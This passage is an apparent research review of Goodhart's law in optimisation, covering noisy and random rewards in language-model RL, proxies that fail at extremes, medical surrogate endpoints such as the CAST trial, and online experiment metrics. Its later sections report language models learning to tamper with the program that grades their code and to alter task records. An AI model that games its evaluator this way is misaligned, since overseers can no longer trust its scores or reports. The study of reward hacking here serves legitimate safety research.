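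Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They derived an upper limit on the bias from clipping and concluded that the bias is too small to teach the model anything. In their analysis, clipping makes the model more deterministic, but this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which they take as evidence that contamination can't fully explain the gains. They suggest that a strong enough model can benefit from a misaligned reward. The Llama result is stronger evidence against the contamination account than the QwQ result, because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen.

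Part of the gain may not be real. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the original paper, notes that the untrained model's true score may have been 64.3% instead of the reported 49.4%. If so, random rewards added about 6.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with ordinary prompting before anyone claims that its reasoning has improved.

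None of these explanations rules out the others, and the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Whatever the cause, experiments on reward noise need a random-reward control, because only about 8 of the 29 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from correct rewards depended on the rewards being correct.

The choice of random control also matters. When Zhu and Kang used random integers as the answer key, the same model fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained accuracy. Almost no answer matches such a key, and one that matches by chance may get a very large advantage because it is the only one in its group to be rewarded.

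The code-generation experiments are safer in this respect because they included a control. In Rad and colleagues' arm with a J of zero, the reward for every answer was a coin toss, and the model gained only 0.6 points. In Plesner and colleagues' study, the arm with 50% noise averaged 0.355 at the late checkpoints, below the untrained model, with very large differences between seeds. The improvements at lower noise rates therefore depended on the signal left in the rewards.

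It is less certain how far these results apply beyond Qwen. The training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey relied almost entirely on Qwen models. Most dealt with mathematics, and few trained a model above 32 billion parameters. In one of these studies, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Shao and colleagues also retested two published training methods that used very little supervision, and found that both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others.

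J also treats all wrong answers alike. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified setting that a reward error has a negligible effect if it falls on an answer the language model almost never gives. An error can even help if it denies reward to a mediocre but common answer that would otherwise delay learning. Two language models can therefore respond differently to the same verifier.

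### What a correct verifier gains

Replacing a verifier that makes random errors with a correct one mostly saves time, and the saving matters most when J is small. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, removing 20% noise gained less than a point, while removing 40% noise gained about 8 points.

The correct verifier can also raise final accuracy when training stops early, as it did for Rad and colleagues, or when the developer adds a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, and training settles where that pull balances the push from the reward. Noise weakens the push, so training settles closer to the starting point. If the starting model is wrong 80% of the time and the penalty's strength is a tenth of the step size η, the accuracy predicted by Rad and colleagues' equation settles at about 87% with a perfect verifier, but at 69% with one that flips a quarter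 of its verdicts, even with more training.

This may explain some of the larger losses in the literature. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. Clipping made a much larger difference in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, where the true reward under 15% noise ended at 0.678 with clipping and 0.083 without it. A developer with a noisy verifier might therefore gain more from a stable optimiser than from a better verifier.

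Another option is to run the noisy verifier several times and take the majority verdict. If it flips each verdict independently 20% of the time, the majority of three verdicts is wrong about 10% of the time, which raises J from 0.6 to 0.79. This works only for errors that vary between checks. A wrong answer key produces the same error every time, so the developer has to correct the labels.

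## Proxies that fail at the edge of the distribution

Random errors in a reward mostly slow learning down. In an extremal failure, optimising harder makes the result worse, and this can happen even if the proxy has no random error.

A proxy may fail at extreme values because its formula is too simple, or because a different formula applies there, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change of regime. In the first case, a designer might assume that G = M when the true relationship is G = M − 0.02M³. The missing term lowers G by only 0.02 when M is 1, but by 2.5 when M is 5. Wind speed is an example of the second case, because it depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, a change that can be seen only in data from above the boundary.

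A limit on which values of M and G can occur together can have a similar effect, as with the disc in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Suppose the disc's radius is 5 and the correlation between M and G is 0.8. At M = 3, the trend predicts a G of 2.4, and the disc allows values up to 4. At M = 4.9, the trend predicts 3.9, but the disc allows at most 1.

### A proxy that folds back

A noise-free example shows which outcome data can correct a change of regime. Each candidate's proxy score, M, is a number x drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its true value, G, equals x up to 2 and 4 − x above it, so G rises to a peak of 2 and then folds back. Best-of-n gives these averages:

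| Candidates | Winner's M | Winner's G |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.15 |

The winner's G peaks at about 1.6, with 30 to 40 candidates. Only 2.3% of candidates lie above the fold, so M and G have a correlation of 0.99 in the starting pool.

Suppose the designer refits the proxy to the outcomes of 100 ordinary candidates. On average, about two of them lie above 2, and there is only a one in eight chance that any lies above 3, where best-of-1,000 usually finds its winner. Even with unlimited data from the ordinary pool, a straight-line fit still rises, with a slope of 0.95, so it ranks the candidates exactly as before and best-of-n picks the same winners. A more flexible curve could bend at 2, but a little luck in the outcomes would hide the bend. Candidates above 2 fall short of the old trend by about 0.75 on average,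 and if luck has a standard deviation of 1, the average of two outcomes has a standard error almost as large, about 0.7.

Suppose the designer runs best-of-1,000 a hundred times and observes each winner's outcome. Nearly all the winners lie above 2, and their true values average 2.5 less than their scores, so the failure is obvious. If the designer adds these outcomes to the ordinary ones and fits a curve that captures the fold, best-of-1,000 picks candidates close to the peak, with an average G of about 1.99. Stopping at the best moment with the old proxy would have given only 1.6. Gao and colleagues' prediction about relabelling relies on this kind of correction.

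The designer still needs the ordinary outcomes. Among the winners, G is 4 − M, so a straight line fitted to them alone slopes downwards. An optimiser that used this line would pick the candidate with the lowest M out of 1,000, whose G averages −3.24.

### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives the optimiser a proxy that includes only some of them. In its example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer values the sum of all four, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100.

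Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the optimiser shifts resources towards the proxy, the total can rise to 20, with all four values at 5, before falling to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that optimising any pair of the four attributes eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

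The loss is limited in this version, but the paper's main theorem gives conditions under which it is unlimited. Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall low enough. Optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute then eventually pushes the designer's utility below any chosen level. The model contains no noise, so regressional effects can't explain the loss. The loss fits the extremal pattern, because the same trade between attributes helps at first and does harm only when the optimiser takes it too far. It could also be called causal, because the optimiser changes the world instead of choosing among existing cases.

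The paper also proves that updating the proxy can keep utility rising. At each update, the designer chooses the attributes that, in the current state, would add the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommender example, these are the attributes with the lowest values. The guarantee requires an optimiser that doesn't waste resources and doesn't move too far between updates. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The designer must also be able to observe every attribute, including community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely challenging to measure.

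### Failures that arrive suddenly

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in an Atari game. Some proxies weighted the designer's aims wrongly. Others measured the wrong quantity, or measured the right one in too small an area. They increased the optimisation pressure mainly by training larger neural networks. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly at a particular network size.

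In one traffic simulation, the goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller neural networks let a car merge onto the highway from a ramp. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Someone who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have had little reason to expect this.

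A proxy could fail even when it correlated highly with the goal. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation across 30 runs of each policy they examined. It was lower after training than at the start but usually remained high, even in some tasks where the true reward had fallen. Each correlation covers only runs of the same policy, so it may not reflect a drop in the average true reward between policies.

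The researchers also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, so these detectors couldn't replace observed outcomes. However, the experiments did not isolate extremal failures. Stopping a car to raise the average speed could also be a causal failure, since it raises the proxy in a way that doesn't shorten commutes.

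### Stopping before the edge

If the true reward falls only after a certain amount of optimisation, the designer can try to stop before then. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. They blended pairs of random reward functions to produce proxies at different distances from the goal. The true reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points.

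Their explanation is geometric and resembles the disc example. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a many-sided shape, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction raises both until the policy reaches a face of the shape. The policy must then move along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. The reward functions never change, so the true reward can drop without a change of regime.

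The stopping rule uses an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the goal. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below a threshold proportional to sin θ. This prevented every drop, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule loses this much because it stops as soon as any goal within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the actual goal would have kept rising.

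Outcome data could help here without changing the reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a designer with a resource-intensive way to measure the true reward could use it to estimate θ. But if the estimate is too low, the rule may stop too late.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Another approach keeps the optimiser near behaviour for which the proxy works. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. The proxy and the true reward must have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions that this policy visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy.

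They prove that a penalty on the chi-squared divergence from the base policy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. This divergence grows quickly when a policy often does something that the base policy rarely does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a related bound. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations from the base policy's average, the gain in true reward is at least:

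r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here m is the new policy's average proxy score and χ² is its chi-squared divergence from the base policy.

In the fold-back example, r is 0.99 and the divergence for best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With these values, the formula guarantees an average G of at least 1.25 with 10 candidates, 1.43 with 100 and −0.11 with 1,000. The actual averages are 1.38, 1.46 and 0.76. A designer who knew r could see that 1,000 candidates was a risky choice without knowing where the fold was.

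r is hard to estimate precisely enough. One in ten samples of 100 ordinary candidates contains nobody above 2, in which case the measured correlation would be exactly 1 and the formula would set no limit on optimisation.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and RLHF. Limiting divergence in both the states a policy reaches and its actions led to a higher true reward than limiting divergence in actions alone. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the original method chose the strength of its penalty by checking the true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally know.

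Liu and colleagues instead trained policies against the worst reward function consistent with an assumed r. They chose the r that gave the best worst-case result, and the chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Their policies outperformed those from the earlier method under worst-case rewards, which they were trained for, and were competitive on the true reward.

Both methods depend on recognising when a policy reaches unfamiliar states. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited states that the base policy never reached. The network that estimated the divergence was undertrained, and training it for longer greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network detected no unfamiliar states for any policy, though the researchers caution that it may have missed rare ones.

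### Repairing the proxy with feedback

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collected new information about the goal instead of only limiting the optimiser. Their method trains an agent on the proxy, learns a correction to the proxy by comparing the agent's runs with those of a reference policy, then trains the agent again. The learning rule discourages corrections to runs that the proxy ranked correctly. Where the proxy ranked the worse run higher, the rule favours lowering that run's reward over raising the better run's.

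A simulated judge compared complete runs using the true reward, with some random error. This is a favourable form of outcome grounding because the feedback comes directly from G and covers the whole run. The tests used traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations and a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes, with three random seeds per method.

After two updates, the method did better than every alternative in three of the four tasks. In traffic control it matched a method that learned the reward from scratch. Its agents eventually outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. They also did better than agents that received no new feedback and used Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties to stay near the reference policy. Those penalties work best with a good reference policy, and the reference policies in this experiment were often poor.

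The choice of runs to compare mattered. Another method learned the same kind of correction by comparing the optimised agent's runs with each other, choosing the pairs whose ranking was most uncertain. It did worse, and giving it the new learning rule closed the gap only in traffic control. It probably did worse because comparing two bad runs doesn't show the agent what reasonable behaviour looks like, just as data from the winners alone gave a misleading line in the fold-back example.

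The repair didn't always last. When the researchers optimised the repaired proxies for longer, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from fixing extremal failures. In the insulin task, for example, the proxy was the cost of treatment and the goal was the patient's health, which can conflict at ordinary doses too. (Pan and colleagues had used health risk as the proxy and cost as the goal.)

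### Is this the central mechanism?

Some people take the 2ε bound on the loss from small errors to mean that Goodhart's law is mainly about extremal failure, in which proxies fail outside familiar conditions, and that noise matters little.

There is some support for this. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that independent noise is an implausible model of the problem. The reviewer wrote that the usual worry is a proxy that works in the domain that motivated it but is unrelated or even opposed to the goal elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues also rejected definitions that assume the proxy's error has a fixed maximum, because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states.

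But the 2ε argument covers only errors with a small upper limit. Heavy-tailed noise, which can make high scores worthless, has no such limit. Small errors can also accumulate. A run in the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps, so an error of 0.01 per step could add up to 57.6. A proxy that looks almost perfect at every step could therefore rank whole treatments wrongly.

A case can also be unfamiliar without having an extreme score. If people rarely pad their answers, a padded answer is unfamiliar even when its score is ordinary, and the proxy's failure there is causal. The argument gives good reason to expect the worst failures where nobody has checked the proxy, but those cases need not have the highest scores.

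### When outcomes at the edge are scarce

Outcomes can correct a proxy only where someone has observed them. In the fold-back example, a designer who samples ordinary candidates needs about 740 outcomes, on average, to see one above 3. Optimised candidates reach that region much faster, but the designer has to use them to learn their outcomes.

The outcomes may also arrive too late. Suppose the designer starts with best-of-10 and doubles the number of candidates every week. The winner's G begins to fall in the fourth week, with 80 candidates. If each outcome takes four weeks to observe, the designer first sees the decline when already using 1,280 candidates, and by then the average G has dropped from its peak of 1.6 to about 0.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's limit on how far the optimiser may move between updates would prevent this, but a designer who doesn't know where the fold is can't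 tell how strict the limit should be.

Observing the edge can also be expensive and slow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated their judge because collecting that many preferences from human experts would have cost too much. One run of the insulin task represents 20 days of treatment, so each comparison outside a simulation would require 20 days under each policy, including the one that might be exploiting the proxy and harming the patient.

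## Proxies that can be raised without raising the goal

Causal Goodhart can occur even when a designer has outcomes for every value of the proxy, if those outcomes come from cases where nobody was trying to raise the proxy. It requires neither noise nor extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it can occur even when the designer perfectly understands the original relationship between the proxy and the goal, because the designer's own action changes that relationship. In their example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills, then builds so many that they alter the wind.

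### Three places to intervene

Suppose a Spanish tutor wants pupils to remember more words (G) and judges progress by their marks on a written test (M). The three causal structures correspond to three places where the tutor could intervene.

The tutor might act on a cause shared by G and M. Motivated pupils study more and take more care in tests, so motivation raises both. A tutor who motivates the whole class helps pupils learn, but marks then become a poorer guide to which pupils know most.

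Alternatively, the tutor might act on an intermediate variable on the path from G to M. Pupils' knowledge determines what they write, which determines their mark. Dictating the answers raises the mark without teaching pupils the material.

Finally, the tutor might change the marks in the register, which is called metric manipulation.

### Half a unit or nothing

Let Z be motivation, with G = Z + e and M = Z + u, where Z, e and u are independent and each has mean zero and variance 1. The covariance of G and M is 1 and the variance of M is 2, so expected G rises by half a unit for each unit of M. That holds only for selection:

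| Action | Change in M | Change in expected G |
|---|---|---|
| Select cases whose M is one unit higher | 1 | 0.5 |
| Raise Z by one unit | 1 | 1 |
| Set M one unit higher | 1 | 0 |

Selecting the case with the highest M from 100 natural cases gives an average M of 3.55 and an average G of 1.77. Raising an average case's M by 3.55 leaves its G at zero. A model fitted to logged outcomes predicts a G of 1.77 in both situations, and a million more logged outcomes would make that prediction more precise without correcting it for the second.

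Measuring a few outcomes after an intervention would correct the logged model. Suppose the designer picks 100 cases at random, raises their M by 2, and compares their G with that of 100 untouched cases. The logged model predicts a difference of 1, but the true difference is zero, and the experiment measures it with a standard error of 0.2.

The result also depends on whether the designer records which cases had M raised. Suppose someone raised M by 2 in half the cases. If the records don't show which ones, a line fitted to all of them still has a slope of 1/3. If they do, the fitted model adds 0.5 for each unit of M and subtracts 1 for each case where M was raised. These terms cancel for an increase of 2, so the model correctly predicts no benefit from raising M.

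### An agent that presses the barometer

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) describes an experiment on metric manipulation in which a simulated dog decides whether to wear a coat on its walk. The dog can read a barometer, which usually reflects the air pressure that determines the weather, and it can press a button that sets the reading to high. It earns 8 points for going out without a coat in sun, loses 8 for doing so in rain, earns 4 for wearing a coat in rain, and loses 1 for each period it spends waiting or pressing the button.

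The sun shines 82% of the time after a genuine high reading, so leaving the coat at home is worth 5.12 points on average. After the dog presses the button, the chance of sun is 50%, and leaving the coat at home is worth 0 points on average.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each with the pressure hidden from the dog. DQN, which learns from a stored mixture of past experience, pressed the button on a low reading in all ten runs and averaged 2.05 points. A2C, which learns only from its current policy's actions, waited for a genuine high reading in all ten and averaged 4.15. When the dog could see the pressure, DQN stopped pressing and averaged 5.39.

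The reward was the real outcome of the walk, so it was fully grounded, but DQN still learned to manipulate the reading. Ashton suggests that DQN's memory mixed high readings that occurred naturally with ones it had produced by pressing, which is the same mistake as pooling the records without noting whose M was raised. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the algorithms also differ in other ways and trained for different lengths of time. Ashton thinks that showing the learner its previous actions might solve the problem, but did not test this.

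### What medicine learned from CAST

Clinical researchers have run this kind of test for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as cholesterol or tumour size, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival.

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress these beats save lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and checked the effect with heart monitors. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 75% of them. The investigators randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo, so they already knew that the drugs could reduce the proxy, extra heartbeats.

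Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The relative risk of death was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). For non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, it was 3.6. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo.

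In CAST and its successor trial, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. Ease of suppression predicted a better outcome, even though suppressing the beats with these two drugs increased deaths.

CAST involved more than metric manipulation. In the model above, setting M leaves G unchanged, but in CAST survival got worse, so the drugs must also have done harm in some way that the heartbeat count did not capture. The investigators could not say how.

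*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists other surrogates that failed in a similar way. Hormone replacement therapy improved women's blood lipids but increased heart attacks and deaths, and fluoride increased bone density but also increased fractures.

### When a surrogate can be trusted

Statisticians use the term surrogate paradox for a treatment that improves the surrogate and worsens the outcome, although the two are positively associated. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out:

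- Patients with a higher surrogate tend to have a better outcome.
- The treatment does not lower the surrogate anywhere in its distribution.
- At any given value of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

Raising M in the model above satisfies the first two conditions but violates the third. The expected G is 1.5 for a case with a natural M of 3, but 1 for a case that reached 3 because someone added a point. Checking the third condition requires outcome data from treated patients, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

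Past trials can help because they recorded outcomes after earlier interventions. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, describe a framework with three levels of evidence. The weakest is a plausible biological link. The next is an association between the surrogate and the outcome among individual patients, which is evidence about selection. The strongest is an association, across randomised trials, between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. Randomisation matters because a patient's baseline health can influence the choice of treatment, the surrogate and the outcome, as *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* explains.

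Some surrogates pass the strictest test, which is whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the clinical outcome. In 66 randomised trials of treatments for kidney disease, the treatments' effects on the rate of decline in kidney filtration explained 97% of the variation in their effects on a clinical endpoint that included kidney failure. This makes causal sense because nobody reaches kidney failure without a decline in filtration.

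Even a validated surrogate may work for only some interventions. Taylor and colleagues note that LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular deaths with statins but seems less predictive with fibrates, another class of lipid-lowering drug. Results measured on the outcome itself can also be overgeneralized. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result from patients who had had a heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) addresses the risk that a surrogate that worked in completed studies will fail in the next one, and notes that existing methods for estimating this risk rely on strong assumptions, such as linear relationships.

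*Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) shows that when a budget covers only some patients, choosing them by a surrogate can be worse than choosing at random, even if treatment improves both the surrogate and the goal for everyone. Suppose treatment raises the surrogate M by 3 and the goal G by 1 in half of patients, and M by 1 and G by 2 in the other half. If the budget covers half of all patients, ranking by M raises G by 1 per treated patient, while choosing at random raises it by 1.5 on average.

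### Proxy metrics in online experiments

Thousands of times a year, companies that run websites and apps want to know how a change will affect outcomes such as the number of active users in six months, but most experiments last a few weeks at most. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities agreed on at a workshop.

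The experts expect bias when a company learns a proxy from logged behaviour, because keen users are more active both now and later. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, estimates from several non-experimental methods were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The experts therefore prefer proxies learned from past experiments, and they say a company can't validate any proxy without running at least some long experiments.

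They also think that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision made after two weeks would have matched the one made after two months. The exceptions cluster in a few areas, such as content quality. When Facebook removed some quality controls from the ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

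These reassuring figures presumably come mostly from changes that nobody designed to raise the proxy. By contrast, one participant described how a company might find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity rises, but the reason it predicted day-60 activity is gone. The participant called this metric gaming, and it is a clear case of setting M.

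Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, found that logged associations can still help a company choose among proxies. Researchers usually estimate an experiment's effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome from the same customers. If the treatment group happens to contain more keen shoppers, both estimates rise, even if the treatment did nothing. Several companies have developed corrections that remove this shared error.

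Provenzano measured how well proxies agreed with the outcome in 262 past experiments, and removed their shared error by estimating each experiment's effect on the proxy from one random half of the customers and its effect on the outcome from the other half. Ranking 69 candidate proxies by the shared error gave a similar order to ranking them by this cleaner measure (rank correlation 0.65). In simulations based on the same archive, the uncorrected method put two proxies in the right order 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the most aggressive correction. The correction narrowed the differences between proxies but left most of the noise in place.

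An association between a proxy and the goal among customers doesn't show what will happen when a company tries to raise the proxy, but it can help the company choose which proxy to raise. The evidence for this comes from a single archive, in which a few experiments provided most of the information. The association would mislead a company whose changes often move clicks and satisfaction in opposite directions. Customers who click more may also be more satisfied, even though clickbait raises clicks and lowers satisfaction.

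When a company can observe the outcome as well as the proxy, it has to decide how much weight to give each. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives weights that shift towards the outcome as experiments get larger. With the settings of Chou's main simulation, where true effects on the two have a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the proxy 93% of the weight at 1,000 users per group and 11% at 20,000. Effects on the proxy are ten times as large in that simulation, so the proxy still has substantial influence at 11%. The weights depend on how the proxy and the outcome moved together in past experiments, so they would be wrong for the seven-day notifications, which break that pattern.

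High agreement between proxy and outcome can also be an artefact of the test. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) reports that decisions based on early engagement matched the correct decision in 98.4% of 80 simulated experiments, averaged over two datasets. But launching was correct in 79 of the 80, so launching every time without looking at any proxy would have done just as well.

### Scores that ignore what does not cause quality

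A reward model trained on people's preferences between ordinary answers is also a model of logged data, so it can learn to reward length, which a language model can increase by padding its answers.

A causal reward model is meant to respond only to features that change the quality of an answer. One way to train it is to alter a single irrelevant feature of an answer, such as its length or layout, and label the two versions as equally good. Each pair is a small intervention that provides information natural answers lack. The method depends on someone knowing which features are irrelevant and on the edit changing nothing else.

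Rephrasing a model's answers can show how much of its improvement is real. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model against a reward model that scores the steps of a solution. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, because that part had depended on wording rather than reasoning.

Whether a score should use a non-causal feature depends on whether the optimiser can change that feature. In the model with the shared cause Z, M has no effect on G, so a strictly causal score would leave M out. This protects against manipulation, but a designer who is only choosing among natural cases would lose the whole 1.77 gained by taking the best of 100.

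Strategic regression applies this idea to people who respond to a scoring rule. Suppose a formula fitted to past pupils gives half a point for each unit of vocabulary practice and half a point for each unit of exam technique, but only practice helps them remember words, by half a point per unit. If adding x units of either takes effort equivalent to x²/2 points, pupils add half a unit of each. Their score rises by 0.5 and G by 0.25. If the designer drops exam technique from the formula, the score rises by only 0.25, matching G, but G rises no more than before. To raise G further, the designer has to reward practice more heavily. Learning which features deserve the reward requires outcomes from people who have already responded to a formula.

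### Models that can alter their own evaluator

The most direct way for a model to manipulate a metric is to change the program that marks its work. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small language models on programming problems with and without the ability to do this, and never prompted them to use it. The comparison is close to a test of causal Goodhart, though Wu and Tang don't present it as one, because it adds or removes a way to raise the metric while keeping the task the same.

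| Model | Access during training | Tampering rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |

Wu and Tang gave every model access to the evaluator when measuring tampering, and removed that access when measuring problem-solving. The models trained without access rarely tampered even when they could. Those trained with access solved far fewer problems once they lost it, so tampering had displaced honest work as well as inflating the score.

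The models turned to tampering sooner when honest work earned less reward, so access alone did not determine the outcome. Both models tried tampering early, mostly failed, and went back to solving problems before returning to tampering with more success. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B still returned to tampering.

Wu and Tang also tried penalising answers when the model's internal activity suggested a shortcut. This cut Phi-4-mini's tampering rate to 24.9% and raised the share of problems solved to 12.0%. Blocking access to the evaluator improved both measures more, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is generally the simpler fix.

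In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. Each model received a reward when the evaluator accepted its answer. The researchers also checked the answer against the original puzzle, but did not show the model the result. Two of the eight models learned to tamper from reinforcement learning alone.

Tampering could also come from earlier training. The researchers first trained some models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, keeping every example that the evaluator accepted. About 1.2% of them contained tampering. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B, which had not tampered before, tampered in more than 96% of its answers. When the researchers checked each example against the original puzzle and removed those with tampering, the rate stayed near zero and the share of puzzles solved rose to about 78%,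 the highest of any condition.

This method is a form of outcome grounding that does not change the reward. The designer checks true outcomes once, before reinforcement learning starts, and the optimiser still trains on M. The method stopped a model from inheriting the habit of tampering. The researchers did not test it on the two models that had discovered tampering by themselves, and there is little reason to expect it to work on them.

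*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles and included the experimental arm most relevant to grounding, in which the reward came from an original copy of the evaluator. It compared this gold reward with a method that adds a second reward for resembling human demonstrations, and that method reached almost the same accuracy. Tampering appeared briefly around step 30, then fell to nearly zero, possibly because the tampered answers had become easy to tell from human ones.

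### When the outcome record is within reach

In these tampering experiments, a program ran the model's code and recorded whether it passed, so the rewards were in one sense already grounded in observed outcomes. They failed because the model could change the record without changing the outcome.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a unit of honest effort raises G, M and the recorded outcome by 0.3 each. A unit of tampering raises M by 1 and the recorded outcome by k, and does nothing for G. If the reward gives weight w to the recorded outcome and the rest to M, honest effort pays better only when w is greater than 0.7/(1 − k):

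| Effect of tampering on the outcome record (k) | Weight the outcome needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 70% |
| 0.1 | More than 78% |
| 0.2 | More than 87.5% |
| 0.3 or more | No weight is enough |

Tampering is still the better strategy when the reward is half proxy and half outcome, even if nobody can alter the outcome record. In the earlier example with noise alone, the best mixture gave the outcome a weight of only 20%. A designer who chose the weights to deal with noise would therefore still reward exploiting a causal flaw more than improving the outcome.

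Replacing M entirely with the recorded outcome removes the incentive to manipulate M, provided the optimiser can change the record only by changing G. CAST met this condition because a drug can change a count of deaths only by causing or preventing them. A file of test results that the model can edit doesn't meet it, and neither does a rating from a person whose expectations the model has shaped.

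Designers may also protect the wrong part of the system. Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B nearly always tampered with the evaluator, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to tamper on its own, always altered the record of the task instead. Locking the evaluator would have stopped only the 7B model's method.

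## Planted flaws that a trained model can learn to exploit

A model that can't alter its evaluator may still find wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. It can't learn to exploit random errors, but a systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as a word or a layout, that the model can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

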